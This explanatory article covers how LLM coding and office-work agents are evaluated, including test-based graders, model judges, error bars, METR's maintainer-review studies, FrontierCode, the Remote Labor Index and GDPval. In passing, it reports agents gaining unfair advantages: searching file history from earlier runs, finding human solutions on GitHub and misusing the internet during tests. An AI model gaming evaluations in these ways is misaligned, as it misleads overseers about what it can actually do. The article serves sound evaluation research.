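# Why evaluating LLM agents is hard: manual scoring, evaluator bias, output variability and yes-or-no answer formats

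## How an agent is tested and what a score is made of

A large language model (LLM) is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an airline's booking system, and reading their results. There is no sharp line between an agent and a chatbot that occasionally looks something up, and *AI Agents That Matter* treats being an agent as a matter of degree.

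Companies and researchers test agents to compare models, to catch faults before release and to estimate how much work a system could do unsupervised. They usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a way of marking the results. The score is usually a pass rate, the share of attempts marked as successful. It depends only partly on the model, though people tend to read it as a fact about the model. It also depends on the software around the model, which tasks the benchmark's makers chose and how many, how often the agent tried each one, and who or what marked the results.

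### One task from start to finish

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of real programming problems from twelve popular open-source Python projects. On GitHub, which hosts these projects, users file issues (bug reports or requests for features) and programmers respond with pull requests (proposed changes to the code). The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests, which are short programs that run some of the project's code and check the result. They then ran the tests with and without the human fix, and kept only the candidates in which the fix made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks. On average, the codebase has 438,000 lines and the human fix is about 33 lines long.

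One of them, psf__requests-2317, comes from Requests, a library that Python programs use to fetch web pages. A user reported that when a program supplied the word GET as bytes, a raw form of text that Python writes as b'GET', the library sent the b and the quotation marks along with the word. This caused a "404 Not Found" error.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes a complete run, meaning one attempt by an agent, on this task. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have long since overtaken. It received the bug report and the code from before the fix, and it issued ten commands. It found the right file, opened it, searched for the function named in the report and jumped to line 428, where it inserted three lines that turn bytes into ordinary text. Then it wrote a small script that sent a b'GET' request to a public website, ran the script, got a success code back,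 deleted the script and submitted its change.

GPT-4 Turbo could not do any of this alone. It worked inside a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions and runs it in a loop. This scaffold, SWE-agent, shows the model at most 100 lines of a file at once, rejects edits that contain obvious syntax errors, and feeds the output of each command back to the model. The complete record of messages, commands and outputs is called the transcript.

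A grader is whatever turns a run into a score. SWE-bench has a test-based grader, a program that runs fixed checks and returns pass or fail. It restores a clean copy of the old code, adds tests that the agent never saw, applies the agent's change and runs the tests. Some of these hidden tests fail on the old code and pass with the human fix, so they check that the bug is gone. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, an algebra library, where a function crashed on the input (2*x)/(x-1). The test calls the function with that input and checks the answer. The other hidden tests pass both before and after the human fix, so they check that the agent has not broken anything. Every task has at least one test for the fix, and the median task has 51 for existing behaviour. The attempt fails if any of these tests fails or if the program cannot apply the agent's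 change to the code.

This standard is fairly demanding. In a task from Sphinx, a documentation generator, a model edited the right function but wrote it as though a certain setting were always on, so the edit failed a hidden test that turned the setting off. GPT-4 Turbo's change to Requests passed all its tests.

Whether an agent passes depends on both the model and the scaffold. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 more self-contained tasks, Yang and colleagues got 2.67% from GPT-4 Turbo when it wrote its change in a single step from files picked by a search program, 11% when it had a plain command line and 18% with SWE-agent. The scaffold still matters with stronger models. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, got 33% from DeepSeek's R1-0528 model with their own tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. The benchmark's maintainers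 now keep a separate "Bash Only" ranking on the SWE-bench website for comparing the models themselves.

### Why agents are harder to grade than single answers

Unlike a multiple-choice question, the Requests task has no single correct answer. The human programmer fixed the bug differently, by swapping one function for another, and both fixes work. A grader that required a particular sequence of commands or exact wording of the code would reject good work. For this reason, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, warns against checking an agent's steps and advises grading what the agent produced.

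Mistakes also accumulate over long tasks. If each of 20 steps goes right 98% of the time and the agent can't repair errors, the task succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98 to the 20th power). Real agents do repair some errors. In SWE-agent's runs with GPT-4 Turbo, an attempt to edit a file had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after a single failed edit the chance fell to 57.2%. Some of that drop is presumably because the edits that failed were harder to begin with, so it overstates the effect of the first failure.

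The environment, meaning the computer, files and websites that the agent works with, can also change a score even if the agent stays the same. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) lists the Requests task among 34 in SWE-bench Lite with flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail the same solution. The researchers therefore ran the tests 11 times and took the majority verdict. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the file history left by earlier runs. The number of tasks can also depend on the machines. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results on 484 of that benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones that the research organisation could validate on its own infrastructure.

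Finally, the grader may have to assess something other than an answer, such as a change the agent made or a document it wrote. An agent that books flights might end its transcript by saying that the flight is booked, but the grader needs to know whether a reservation exists in the airline's database, which a program can check. If the agent's job was to write a market report, experts may well disagree about whether the report is complete.

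### People, programs and model judges

The three kinds of grader are people, programs and model judges. A model judge is a language model instructed to grade another model's work. In the comparison below, the information on cost and speed comes from Anthropic.

| Grader | Cost | Speed | What it can take into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Low | Fast | Only the conditions that its author wrote down, such as test results or a database entry |
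| Model judge | Higher than a program | Fast enough for large numbers of runs | Free text, tone, style and the transcript, though its verdict can change from one reading to the next |
| Person | High | Slow | Anything an expert would notice, including whether the work is fit for use |

The Requests run illustrates the last column. Yang and colleagues read through the successful run and noticed that the project already had a helper function that does the same job as the agent's three new lines. The human fix used that function. Duplicated code tends to make a project harder to maintain, and a careful reviewer might have sent the change back, but no test of what the code does could detect the duplication.

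Cost usually determines whether a program, a model or a person does the scoring. Anthropic advises using programs where possible, model judges where the task needs them, and people to check a sample. Any of the three can accept bad work (a false pass) or reject good work (a false fail). To look for these errors in a model judge, researchers usually compare its verdicts with those of people. Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 248 failed runs into nine types of failure, and it agreed with them 87% of the time on a sample they had labelled by hand.

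Whether 87% is good depends on how often two graders would agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two graders each mark the same 100 runs, each passes 80 of them, and they give the same verdict on 88. If they had assigned their passes at random, both would have said "pass" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of runs and "fail" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for a chance agreement of 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.63. If each grader instead passes 90 runs and they still agree on 88, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa drops to 0.33. Raw agreement is therefore misleadingly high when nearly all the work passes or nearly all of it fails, which is common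 on benchmarks that are very easy or very hard for the agent. Chance probably accounts for less of GPT-4o's 87% than it would in a pass-or-fail judgment, because there were nine categories to choose from, but the raw figure isn't enough to calculate how much less.

### How far off a pass rate can be

Suppose the grader makes no mistakes at all. A pass rate is still an estimate from a limited number of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as random draws from a much larger imaginary pool, and asks how far the score on the draw is likely to lie from the score on the pool. For pass-or-fail results the standard error, the typical size of that gap, is

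SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the pass rate and n the number of tasks. A range of 1.96 standard errors either side gives a 95% confidence interval: over many repetitions, about 95% of intervals made this way would contain the true value. For an agent that passes 60% of its tasks:

| Tasks | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.0 points | 60% ± 21 points |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 60% ± 10 points |
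| 500 | 2.2 points | 60% ± 4 points |

An agent with 12 passes out of 20 might have a true pass rate anywhere from 39% to 81%, and the formula for this interval is only rough with so few tasks. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many. Grading the extra tasks is easy for a program but laborious for experts.

Comparing two agents is harder still. If both score around 60% on separate sets of 500 tasks, the 95% interval for the difference between them is about 6 points either way, so a 4-point lead could easily be luck. Miller recommends giving both agents the same tasks and analysing the difference task by task, which removes some of the noise because agents tend to fail the same tasks. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, the interval shrinks to about 4 points either way.

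An agent's score depends partly on chance, both in which tasks are in the benchmark and in how the agent happens to do on each one. Running every task several times and averaging the results reduces only the chance variation in how the agent does. In Miller's example, the agent's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks. A second attempt at every task then cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and further attempts can't cut it by more than two thirds in total.

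The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, which they often are not. Brand and Denain point out that nearly half of SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of the benchmark that human reviewers screened, comes from a single project, the web framework Django. An agent that handles Django's code well will probably do well on many of those tasks, so the 500 tasks provide less information than 500 unrelated ones would. On a reading test where many questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the simple one. The correction for SWE-bench may not be that large, but the interval of 4 points is likely too narrow.

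### Reliability and validity

A small standard error is evidence that a measurement is reliable, which means that repeating it gives about the same result. A measurement can be reliable without being valid, which means measuring what it is meant to measure. For example, a program with a badly written check will give the same wrong verdict every time. Adding tasks with the same flaw narrows the confidence interval around the wrong score.

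SWE-bench Verified has had two problems that an error bar would not show. Brand and Denain note that, by the reviewers' estimates, experienced engineers could finish around 90% of its tasks in under an hour. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent can fix small bugs in well-known Python projects, but much weaker evidence about software engineering in general. Because the projects are public, models may also have seen the fixes in training. OpenAI explains in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that it has stopped reporting scores because they increasingly reflect this exposure.

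Four difficulties are common in evaluating agents. The first is manual scoring. People can judge the most, but their time is expensive, so studies that rely on them tend to cover few tasks and have wide confidence intervals. The second is evaluator bias, a consistent lean in one direction by a human or model judge, which adding more tasks does not average out. The third is output variability, since the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run they picked. Some benchmarks therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. The fourth is the yes-or-no format. GPT-4 Turbo's change to Requests and the human programmer's both count as a pass, and the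 score doesn't show that only one of them used the helper function.

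## Code changes graded by hand: two METR studies

GPT-4 Turbo's fix for Requests passed every test, but the project's maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes to accept, might still not have accepted it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure how often this would happen in two studies. People read changes written by agents and decided whether a project could merge them (add them to its main codebase). In both studies, far fewer changes were good enough to merge than passed the tests. The August 2025 study is too small to show how many fewer. The March 2026 study is much larger, but its main result depends on a correction for how strict the reviewers were.

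### Fifteen changes, none ready to merge

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, used 18 issues from two open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with about 8 million lines of code, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool with about 100,000. All 18 had been part of METR's earlier trial of how AI tools affect experienced developers' speed, so METR knew how long each had taken a human. The times ranged from 20 minutes to four hours and averaged 1.3 hours. METR considered only issues for which the human author had written tests, and started with the shortest.

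The agent was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic scaffold. It got the text of the issue and a working copy of the project from before the human fix, but not the tests. Its code passed all of the human author's tests 38% of the time (95% confidence interval: ±19 percentage points). The agent had internet access, and METR excluded several runs in which it found the human's solution on GitHub.

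METR then picked one run per issue at random and read the agent's submitted change. It ran out of time to review three of the changes. Of the 15 it did review, four had passed the tests. The reviewers were METR's own researchers, not the projects' maintainers, and they knew that an agent had written the code. They looked for five kinds of problem and counted a change as mergeable only if it had none of them.

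| Problem | Changes that failed the tests | Changes that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few new tests | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other poor quality, such as wordy or brittle code | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

None of the 15 changes was mergeable. Each had at least three of the five problems, and the average was 3.8. The reviewers found the core function wrong in one change that had passed all the tests. Apart from the core function, the changes that passed had about as many problems as those that failed, though four is a very small group to judge from.

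One of the four added a function to stdlib-js that cuts up text by visible characters, so that an emoji made of several codes stays in one piece. METR judged the agent's version functionally identical to the human's, but it was longer, didn't use an existing function for counting such characters, checked its inputs unnecessarily, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR put the repair time at 15 minutes.

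Another added a function that runs a given piece of code on every element of an array. The agent's version returned the array, while the human's returned nothing. The issue didn't specify which was right, and no test checked this. METR accepted the core function but estimated that fixing the tests, documentation and formatting would take 30 minutes. In Hypothesis, the agent's change failed two of the tests because it ignored settings that a user had registered. METR thought this one needed only 20 minutes of work, so a change that fails the tests can be closer to finished than one that passes.

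METR estimated that the changes needed an average of 42 minutes of repair each. The four that had passed the tests needed an average of 26 minutes, about a third of the 1.3 hours a human needed for an average issue. METR's reviewers made these estimates by comparing the agent's change with the human one, without asking the original authors, and METR describes them as very rough. If they are close to right, a developer who could quickly understand the agent's change might well save time by starting from it.

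Better instructions might also have prevented some of the problems. Most of the changes lacked documentation for the new code, but METR hadn't asked for it in the prompt. METR did tell the agent to test its work and run the project's formatting checks, but 11 of the 15 changes still had formatting or typing errors. Both projects also have higher standards than many software teams.

### What none out of 15 can support

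METR's first chart of these results showed a confidence interval from 0 to 0 for the share of mergeable changes. METR corrected this a day after publication. The usual standard-error formula produces this mistake because it gives an error of 0 for a rate of 0, whatever the sample size.

With no successes at all, it makes more sense to ask how high the true rate could be before such a run of failures became surprising. Suppose that each change independently has a chance r of being mergeable. The chance that all 15 fail is then

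(1 − r)¹⁵

which falls to 5% when r is about 18%. So none out of 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0 to about 18% (a one-sided 95% bound). For the four changes that passed the tests, the same calculation gives a bound of about 53%. These four reviews therefore can't rule out that half of this agent's test-passing changes were fit to merge. To bring the bound down to 5%, METR would have had to review 59 changes without finding a single good one.

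Even these bounds assume a random sample of issues, which METR's was not. The issues were short and came with good tests, and most belonged to one project with its own strict conventions. The bounds apply at best to Claude 3.7 Sonnet working on similar issues.

The problem counts are more informative than the verdicts. Every change had at least three problems, so METR could have dropped any two of its five requirements and still found nothing to merge. The finding that no change was mergeable therefore doesn't depend on a few borderline decisions or on one overly strict rule about new tests.

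### Maintainers review 296 changes

METR addressed several of these weaknesses in its March 2026 study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (a PR is a pull request). It recruited four active maintainers by cold email, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. Their three projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and test scores on those 95 were close to scores on the full set.

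The changes came from runs that Epoch AI had already done with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have overtaken all five. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. METR used the 31 failures to check whether the tests had wrongly rejected good work, and found that they had in one of 27 issues. In its main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests.

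METR tried to make the reviews resemble ordinary ones. It uploaded each change to a private GitHub copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. The maintainers either accepted the change or requested revisions, giving a main reason for any request. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written the code. Some differences from ordinary reviews were unavoidable. The projects' automatic checks would not run on such old code, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed a set of tests. METR also deleted leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing new tests. Both decisions favoured the agents.

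Each maintainer reviewed several models' solutions to the same issue, which could have made them more impatient or more lenient over time. METR scheduled the reviews in waves, with each issue appearing at most once per wave, and compared acceptance across waves. It found practically no change (1.6 percentage points per wave, with a standard error of 3.7).

Averaged over the five models, the success rate based on the maintainers' verdicts was 34.9 points below the test score. After METR adjusted for reviewer strictness, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

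The reasons for rejection varied by model. METR sorted them into poor code quality, damage to other code, failure of the core function and a remainder that it could not classify. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more changes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found that more of its changes passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but on many tasks where the older model had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4 failed only on code quality. A pass-or-fail merge rate does not show that progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

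The gap also varied a lot by project. After adjustment, it was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. The difference between pytest and scikit-learn is too large to be sampling error, but pytest had only one reviewer, so we can't tell whether it reflects the project's standards or that reviewer's. Four reviewers are a very small sample of maintainers, however many changes each one reads.

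Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments from a maintainer and revises the work. METR therefore doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and it thinks better prompting would likely fix many of the quality problems. It concludes only that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified does not mean an agent's first attempts would resolve 60% of real issues to a maintainer's satisfaction.

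### The adjustment for reviewer strictness

Maintainers can reject good work, which might partly explain a low acceptance rate. To measure this, METR mixed 47 human-written changes in with the AI ones. These were the original fixes for a random half of the tasks. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had already merged them all.

The maintainers did not think the rest were bad. On average they rated the human changes 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or higher. METR concludes that the last part of a review is fairly subjective. Project standards may also have changed since the original merges. Only one maintainer reviewed each change, so neither the rate of agreement between maintainers nor kappa can be calculated.

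METR treated the 68% as the full mark and divided every model's acceptance rate by it. For example, a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The test scores did not need adjusting, because all of the human fixes pass the tests.

The two published gaps are enough to work out the average levels behind them. If T is the test score and M the unadjusted acceptance rate, then

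T − M = 34.9 and T − M/0.68 = 24.2

which gives a T of about 58% and an M of about 23%. So the maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI changes that had passed the tests, and the adjustment raises this to about 58%. METR's summary that "roughly half" of such changes would not be merged is a little pessimistic, since the adjusted share is closer to 42%.

The adjustment is only as good as the 68%, which comes from 47 reviews. Its 95% interval is about 13 points either way, from 55% to 81%, and METR's confidence intervals leave this uncertainty out. It makes a considerable difference:

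| Assumed acceptance rate for good work | Adjusted AI merge rate | Gap to the test score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no adjustment) | 23% | 35 points |
| 81% | 28% | 30 points |
| 68% (METR's figure) | 33% | 24 points |
| 55% | 41% | 16 points |

Including this uncertainty widens the interval for the gap from about 19–30 points to about 16–33 points. The gap would disappear only if the maintainers' true acceptance rate for human work were about 39%, far below any rate that is plausible given the 47 reviews.

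Dividing by 68% also assumes that reviewers reject about a third of good changes but never accept a bad one. If they also accept 10% of bad changes, the share of test-passing AI changes that are truly good falls from 58% to about 51%. If they accept 20%, it falls to about 40%. The human sample can't show how often reviewers accept bad changes, because it contains only changes that projects had already merged.

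The assumption that reviewers are equally strict with human and AI work is also doubtful. METR didn't tell maintainers who wrote each change, but it admits that they could sometimes have guessed. AI-written code often has a recognisable style, and a maintainer might remember a human fix from when the project merged it. Recognising a human fix would probably push the 68% up and make the AI scores look worse.

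There is good evidence that reviewers treat code differently when they know or suspect that an AI wrote it. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept AI-generated changes than human ones without further explanation, even when both had passed the automatic checks. This held for all eight types of change surveyed, including routine work. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) includes cases from the Python projects Flask and pandas in which the only reason maintainers gave for closing a change was that it looked AI-generated.

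Neither source shows that METR's four maintainers did this. But if suspicion had reduced their acceptance of good AI work from 68% to 55%, the true share of good changes among those that passed the tests would be about 72% instead of 58%. These checks leave the size of the gap much less certain than METR's standard error of 2.7 points implies. Counting a change as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable partly avoids the problem, because that measure depends less on last-minute quibbles. It shrinks the unadjusted gap from 34.9 to 23.8 points.

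An adjusted score of 50% also doesn't mean that a model is half as good as a human programmer, because the human changes were finished work, usually revised after comments, while the AI changes were first attempts. METR warns against using the data to compare people with models.

### The labour of grading by hand

Reviewers' time limited both studies. In August METR left three of its 18 changes unread, and in March it saved time by having the maintainers review only half of the human fixes. That smaller sample is part of why the 68% is so uncertain. If the maintainers had reviewed all 95 or so, the interval would have been about 9 points either way instead of 13. The changes from each new model also have to be graded by hand. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each added more than 60 changes to review, while running the benchmark's tests on another model takes no reviewer time.

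Counting the changes that real projects merge would take much less work than grading by hand, but it measures something else. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examined AI-written changes that reorganised existing Python code and found that developers had merged 73.5% of them. That is nearly twice the 39% that METR's maintainers accepted. Yet many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from Pylint, a program that checks code for errors and bad style.

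A merge is weak evidence that anyone reviewed the code closely. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub receive no review, and that other AI agents do most of the reviewing of the rest. Rejections are also hard to interpret. Maintainers closed most of the pull requests in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* without comment or review.

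Experts can instead write down their grading standards once. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built this way by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers from 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and a detailed marking scheme for each, spending over 40 hours per task, or at least 6,000 hours in total. Programs and a model judge apply the marking schemes, so grading another model takes no more of the maintainers' time. Some criteria are blockers, and a change that fails any of them scores zero.

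In one task, the agent has to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is identical, so a behavioural test would pass. But if someone later changed where the new function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had foreseen this problem and made it a blocker.

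This kind of marking scheme can be applied consistently to any number of models, but it covers only the faults that its author thought of or that the model judge happens to catch when following a general instruction. METR's maintainers could object to anything they noticed. Because FrontierCode uses rules written beforehand, instead of a person reading the code, to decide whether a change should be merged, it would be useful to know how often maintainers reading the changes fresh agree with its verdicts.

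### Whether merge rates improved

The five models METR evaluated came out between June 2024 and September 2025, and their test scores rose considerably from the earlier models to the later ones. METR fitted one straight line to the test scores and another to the adjusted merge rates. Merge rates rose 9.6 points per year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error is 5.5, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 20. METR calls this result only suggestive. If GPT-5 is excluded, so that the sample contains only models that led the field at release, the difference drops to 4.1 points per year, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

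*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a re-analysis on the blog Entropic Thoughts, argued that merge rates had not risen at all since early 2025. It compared three descriptions of METR's data: a rising line, a single step up followed by a flat stretch, and a constant. It tested them with leave-one-out cross-validation, which hides one model, fits each description to the other four, predicts the hidden model's merge rate and repeats this for every model. The Brier scores, a measure of prediction error based on squared error (lower is better), were 0.0129 for the line, 0.0117 for the step and 0.0100 for the constant. The post concluded that language models had not become better at programming for over a year.

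The numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. If the scores are average squared errors, the typical error is their square root, about 11 points for the rising line and 10 for the constant. With 95 tasks per model, each adjusted merge rate is uncertain by about 12 points either way, so a one-point advantage means very little. The method also puts a rising line at a disadvantage in this dataset. Four of the models came out between February and September 2025, so when Claude 3.5 Sonnet is held out, the line has to be extended to eight months before the earliest model it was fitted to. A constant can beat a line here even if the true trend is upward, because five points are too few to estimate a slope.

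Entropic Thoughts is right that METR's data don't demonstrate an improvement during 2025, but they don't demonstrate a standstill either. The mix of models makes any trend harder to judge. Four are from Anthropic and one is from OpenAI, so a difference between the companies' coding styles can look like a change over time.

The post also noted that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for models after Claude Sonnet 4.5. FrontierCode now provides some evidence on later models, though it uses marking schemes instead of fresh reviews. Latent.Space's *[AINews] FrontierCode* (2026), written by someone involved in the project, reports a huge acceleration on one tier of FrontierCode problems going into December 2025, just after the period that METR covered. In June 2026, Lu and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.8, the leading model, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on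 the 50 hardest.

By October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 53.3% on version 1.1 of the benchmark. On the new version, which has larger tasks and stricter criteria, they scored 45.5% and 42.8%. The June and October figures are not strictly comparable. As Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains, version 1.1 gives a zero to runs flagged for unfair use of the internet, and all these scores are weighted marks, not the share of changes that a maintainer would accept. Still, a rise this large makes it hard to believe that the quality of agents' code has not improved since the newest model METR tested. METR's method has not been used to measure how many of the newer models' changes a maintainer would merge.

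## Freelance projects and office work graded by experts: the Remote Labor Index and GDPval

Tests can partly check a code change, but no program can check whether an animated advertisement would satisfy the tree-care company that ordered it. Two benchmarks published in October 2025 cover work of this kind, and both rely on human graders. In the Remote Labor Index, graders decide whether a client would accept the agent's work. In GDPval, experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

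### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used real projects that professionals had already finished. The researchers, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work. This gave them 550 projects. After filtering these and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240, covering 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Video, 3D modelling, graphic design, architecture and audio are among the most common. The professionals had spent a median of 11.5 hours on each project, and a mean of 28.9.

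Each project consists of the client's brief, any files needed for the job and the professional's finished work, or deliverable. The agent gets the brief and the files. Three graders, who are trained workers or subject experts, then independently compare its deliverable with the professional's and choose one of three ratings:

1. The agent's work does not satisfy the brief as well as the professional's, or is much worse, so a reasonable client would not accept it.
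2. It satisfies the brief as well, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the second standard and is also better overall than the professional's.

The majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects with a rating of 2 or 3.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes, the approach Cognition later took with FrontierCode. They found that a deliverable could satisfy every item on the list and still look unprofessional, especially in design work, so they asked graders for a single overall judgment with a written justification. Graders had about 20 minutes per deliverable, could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable, and took 11.4 minutes on average. Many faults were easy to spot, such as a video that ran for 8 seconds when the client wanted 8 minutes.

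The graders agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. They clearly agreed that most of the work was bad, but the figure is weak evidence that they agreed on which deliverables were good, because almost everything failed. The six agents' automation rates ranged from 0.8% to 2.5%, and two graders who each passed a random 3% of deliverables would agree 94.2% of the time. Individual graders probably passed more than 3%, since the majority vote and a later audit could both remove passes. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.41 if each grader passed 5% and 0.62 if each passed 8%.

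Graders also compared pairs of AI deliverables to judge which was closer to acceptable. With three possible answers (the first, the second or neither), they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance. They reached opposite verdicts only 5.9% of the time.

The researchers checked every pass themselves because a handful of false passes could have doubled the score. To look for false fails, two of them regraded a random deliverable from each of 50 projects and found none. This puts the false-fail rate below 5.8% with 95% confidence, which still leaves room for the top score of 2.5% to be much too low. If graders had wrongly rejected 5% of the deliverables, the best agent's true automation rate would have been about three times the published one.

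### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, covers 44 well-paid occupations in which people work mostly on computers, chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work, 30 per occupation. OpenAI released 220 of these, five per occupation, and had experts grade the models' work on them. A task takes a professional about seven hours.

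GDPval uses blind pairwise comparison. An expert in the relevant occupation reads the request and its reference files, opens two or more unlabelled deliverables, ranks them and explains the ranking. The model's deliverable can win, tie or lose against the professional's. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of nine comparisons per task. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the paper, winning or tying 47.6% of the time, though newer models have since overtaken all seven.

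Agreement between two experts who graded the same deliverable was 71%, on a measure that gives half credit when only one of them calls a tie. Choosing at random among the three outcomes would score 56%. Careful experts may still disagree because they value different things. These preferences affect the verdict more as a model's work gets closer to a professional's, and agreement was highest for the weakest models.

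Work that loses a GDPval comparison can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. These experts rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic and thought 23% were better than the professional's. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so it lost at most 61% of its comparisons. If all the deliverables that won or tied were usable, at most about 18% of its work was unfit for use.

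### Expert hours per model

These figures are enough to estimate how much expert time it takes to grade one new model.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 220 |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 3 |
| Graders per attempt | 3 | 3 |
| Judgments per model | 720 | 1,980 |
| Average time per judgment | 11.4 minutes | Over an hour |
| Time per model | About 137 hours | About 2,000 hours or more |

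Grading one model on GDPval would have taken one person roughly a working year, and grading the seven models in the paper about seven years. The true total may be considerably higher. Experts took an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a particular task, which cost $86 in median wages. If every comparison had taken that long, each model would have required about 3,600 hours and $170,000.

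A laboratory with 1,000 hours of expert time could therefore grade seven models on the Remote Labor Index, but it couldn't finish grading even one on GDPval with all nine comparisons per task. With one attempt and one grader per task, it could grade perhaps four models on GDPval, but it couldn't measure how much the agent's work varies between attempts or how much the experts' grades differ.

The Remote Labor Index saves time by grading only one attempt per project, so it can't estimate how much its scores would change if the agent repeated the projects. Grading five full runs would take about 680 hours, and running the agents has become expensive too. In the original study, the average deliverable cost $2.34 to generate. By July 2026, the spending limit for the most expensive model was $150 per project, or up to $36,000 for a full run.

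Patwardhan and colleagues could have used their 1,980 comparisons to cover all 1,320 tasks once, with 660 left over. Including six times as many tasks would have shrunk the error from the choice of tasks by a factor of about 2.4, making the overall score more precise. But repeating comparisons on the same tasks allowed them to measure agreement between experts.

Good work also takes longer to grade than bad work. On the Remote Labor Index, a grader can reject a corrupt file in a minute but has to inspect a plausible building design carefully. If every judgment took the full 20 minutes, grading a model would take 240 hours instead of 137, and the researchers would have many more passes to audit. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, acknowledges that manual grading makes it difficult to test new agents often.

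### What can sway the graders

Graders on the Remote Labor Index know which deliverable is the AI's, and their training covered typical AI faults, such as unreadable text in images and objects that look different from one file to the next. This training presumably helps them find real defects, but they may also search the agent's work harder than a client would. The studies of code review found that people can hold AI work to a higher standard when they know an AI produced it. As a partial safeguard, graders must forgive small flaws in the agent's work if the professional's has similar ones.

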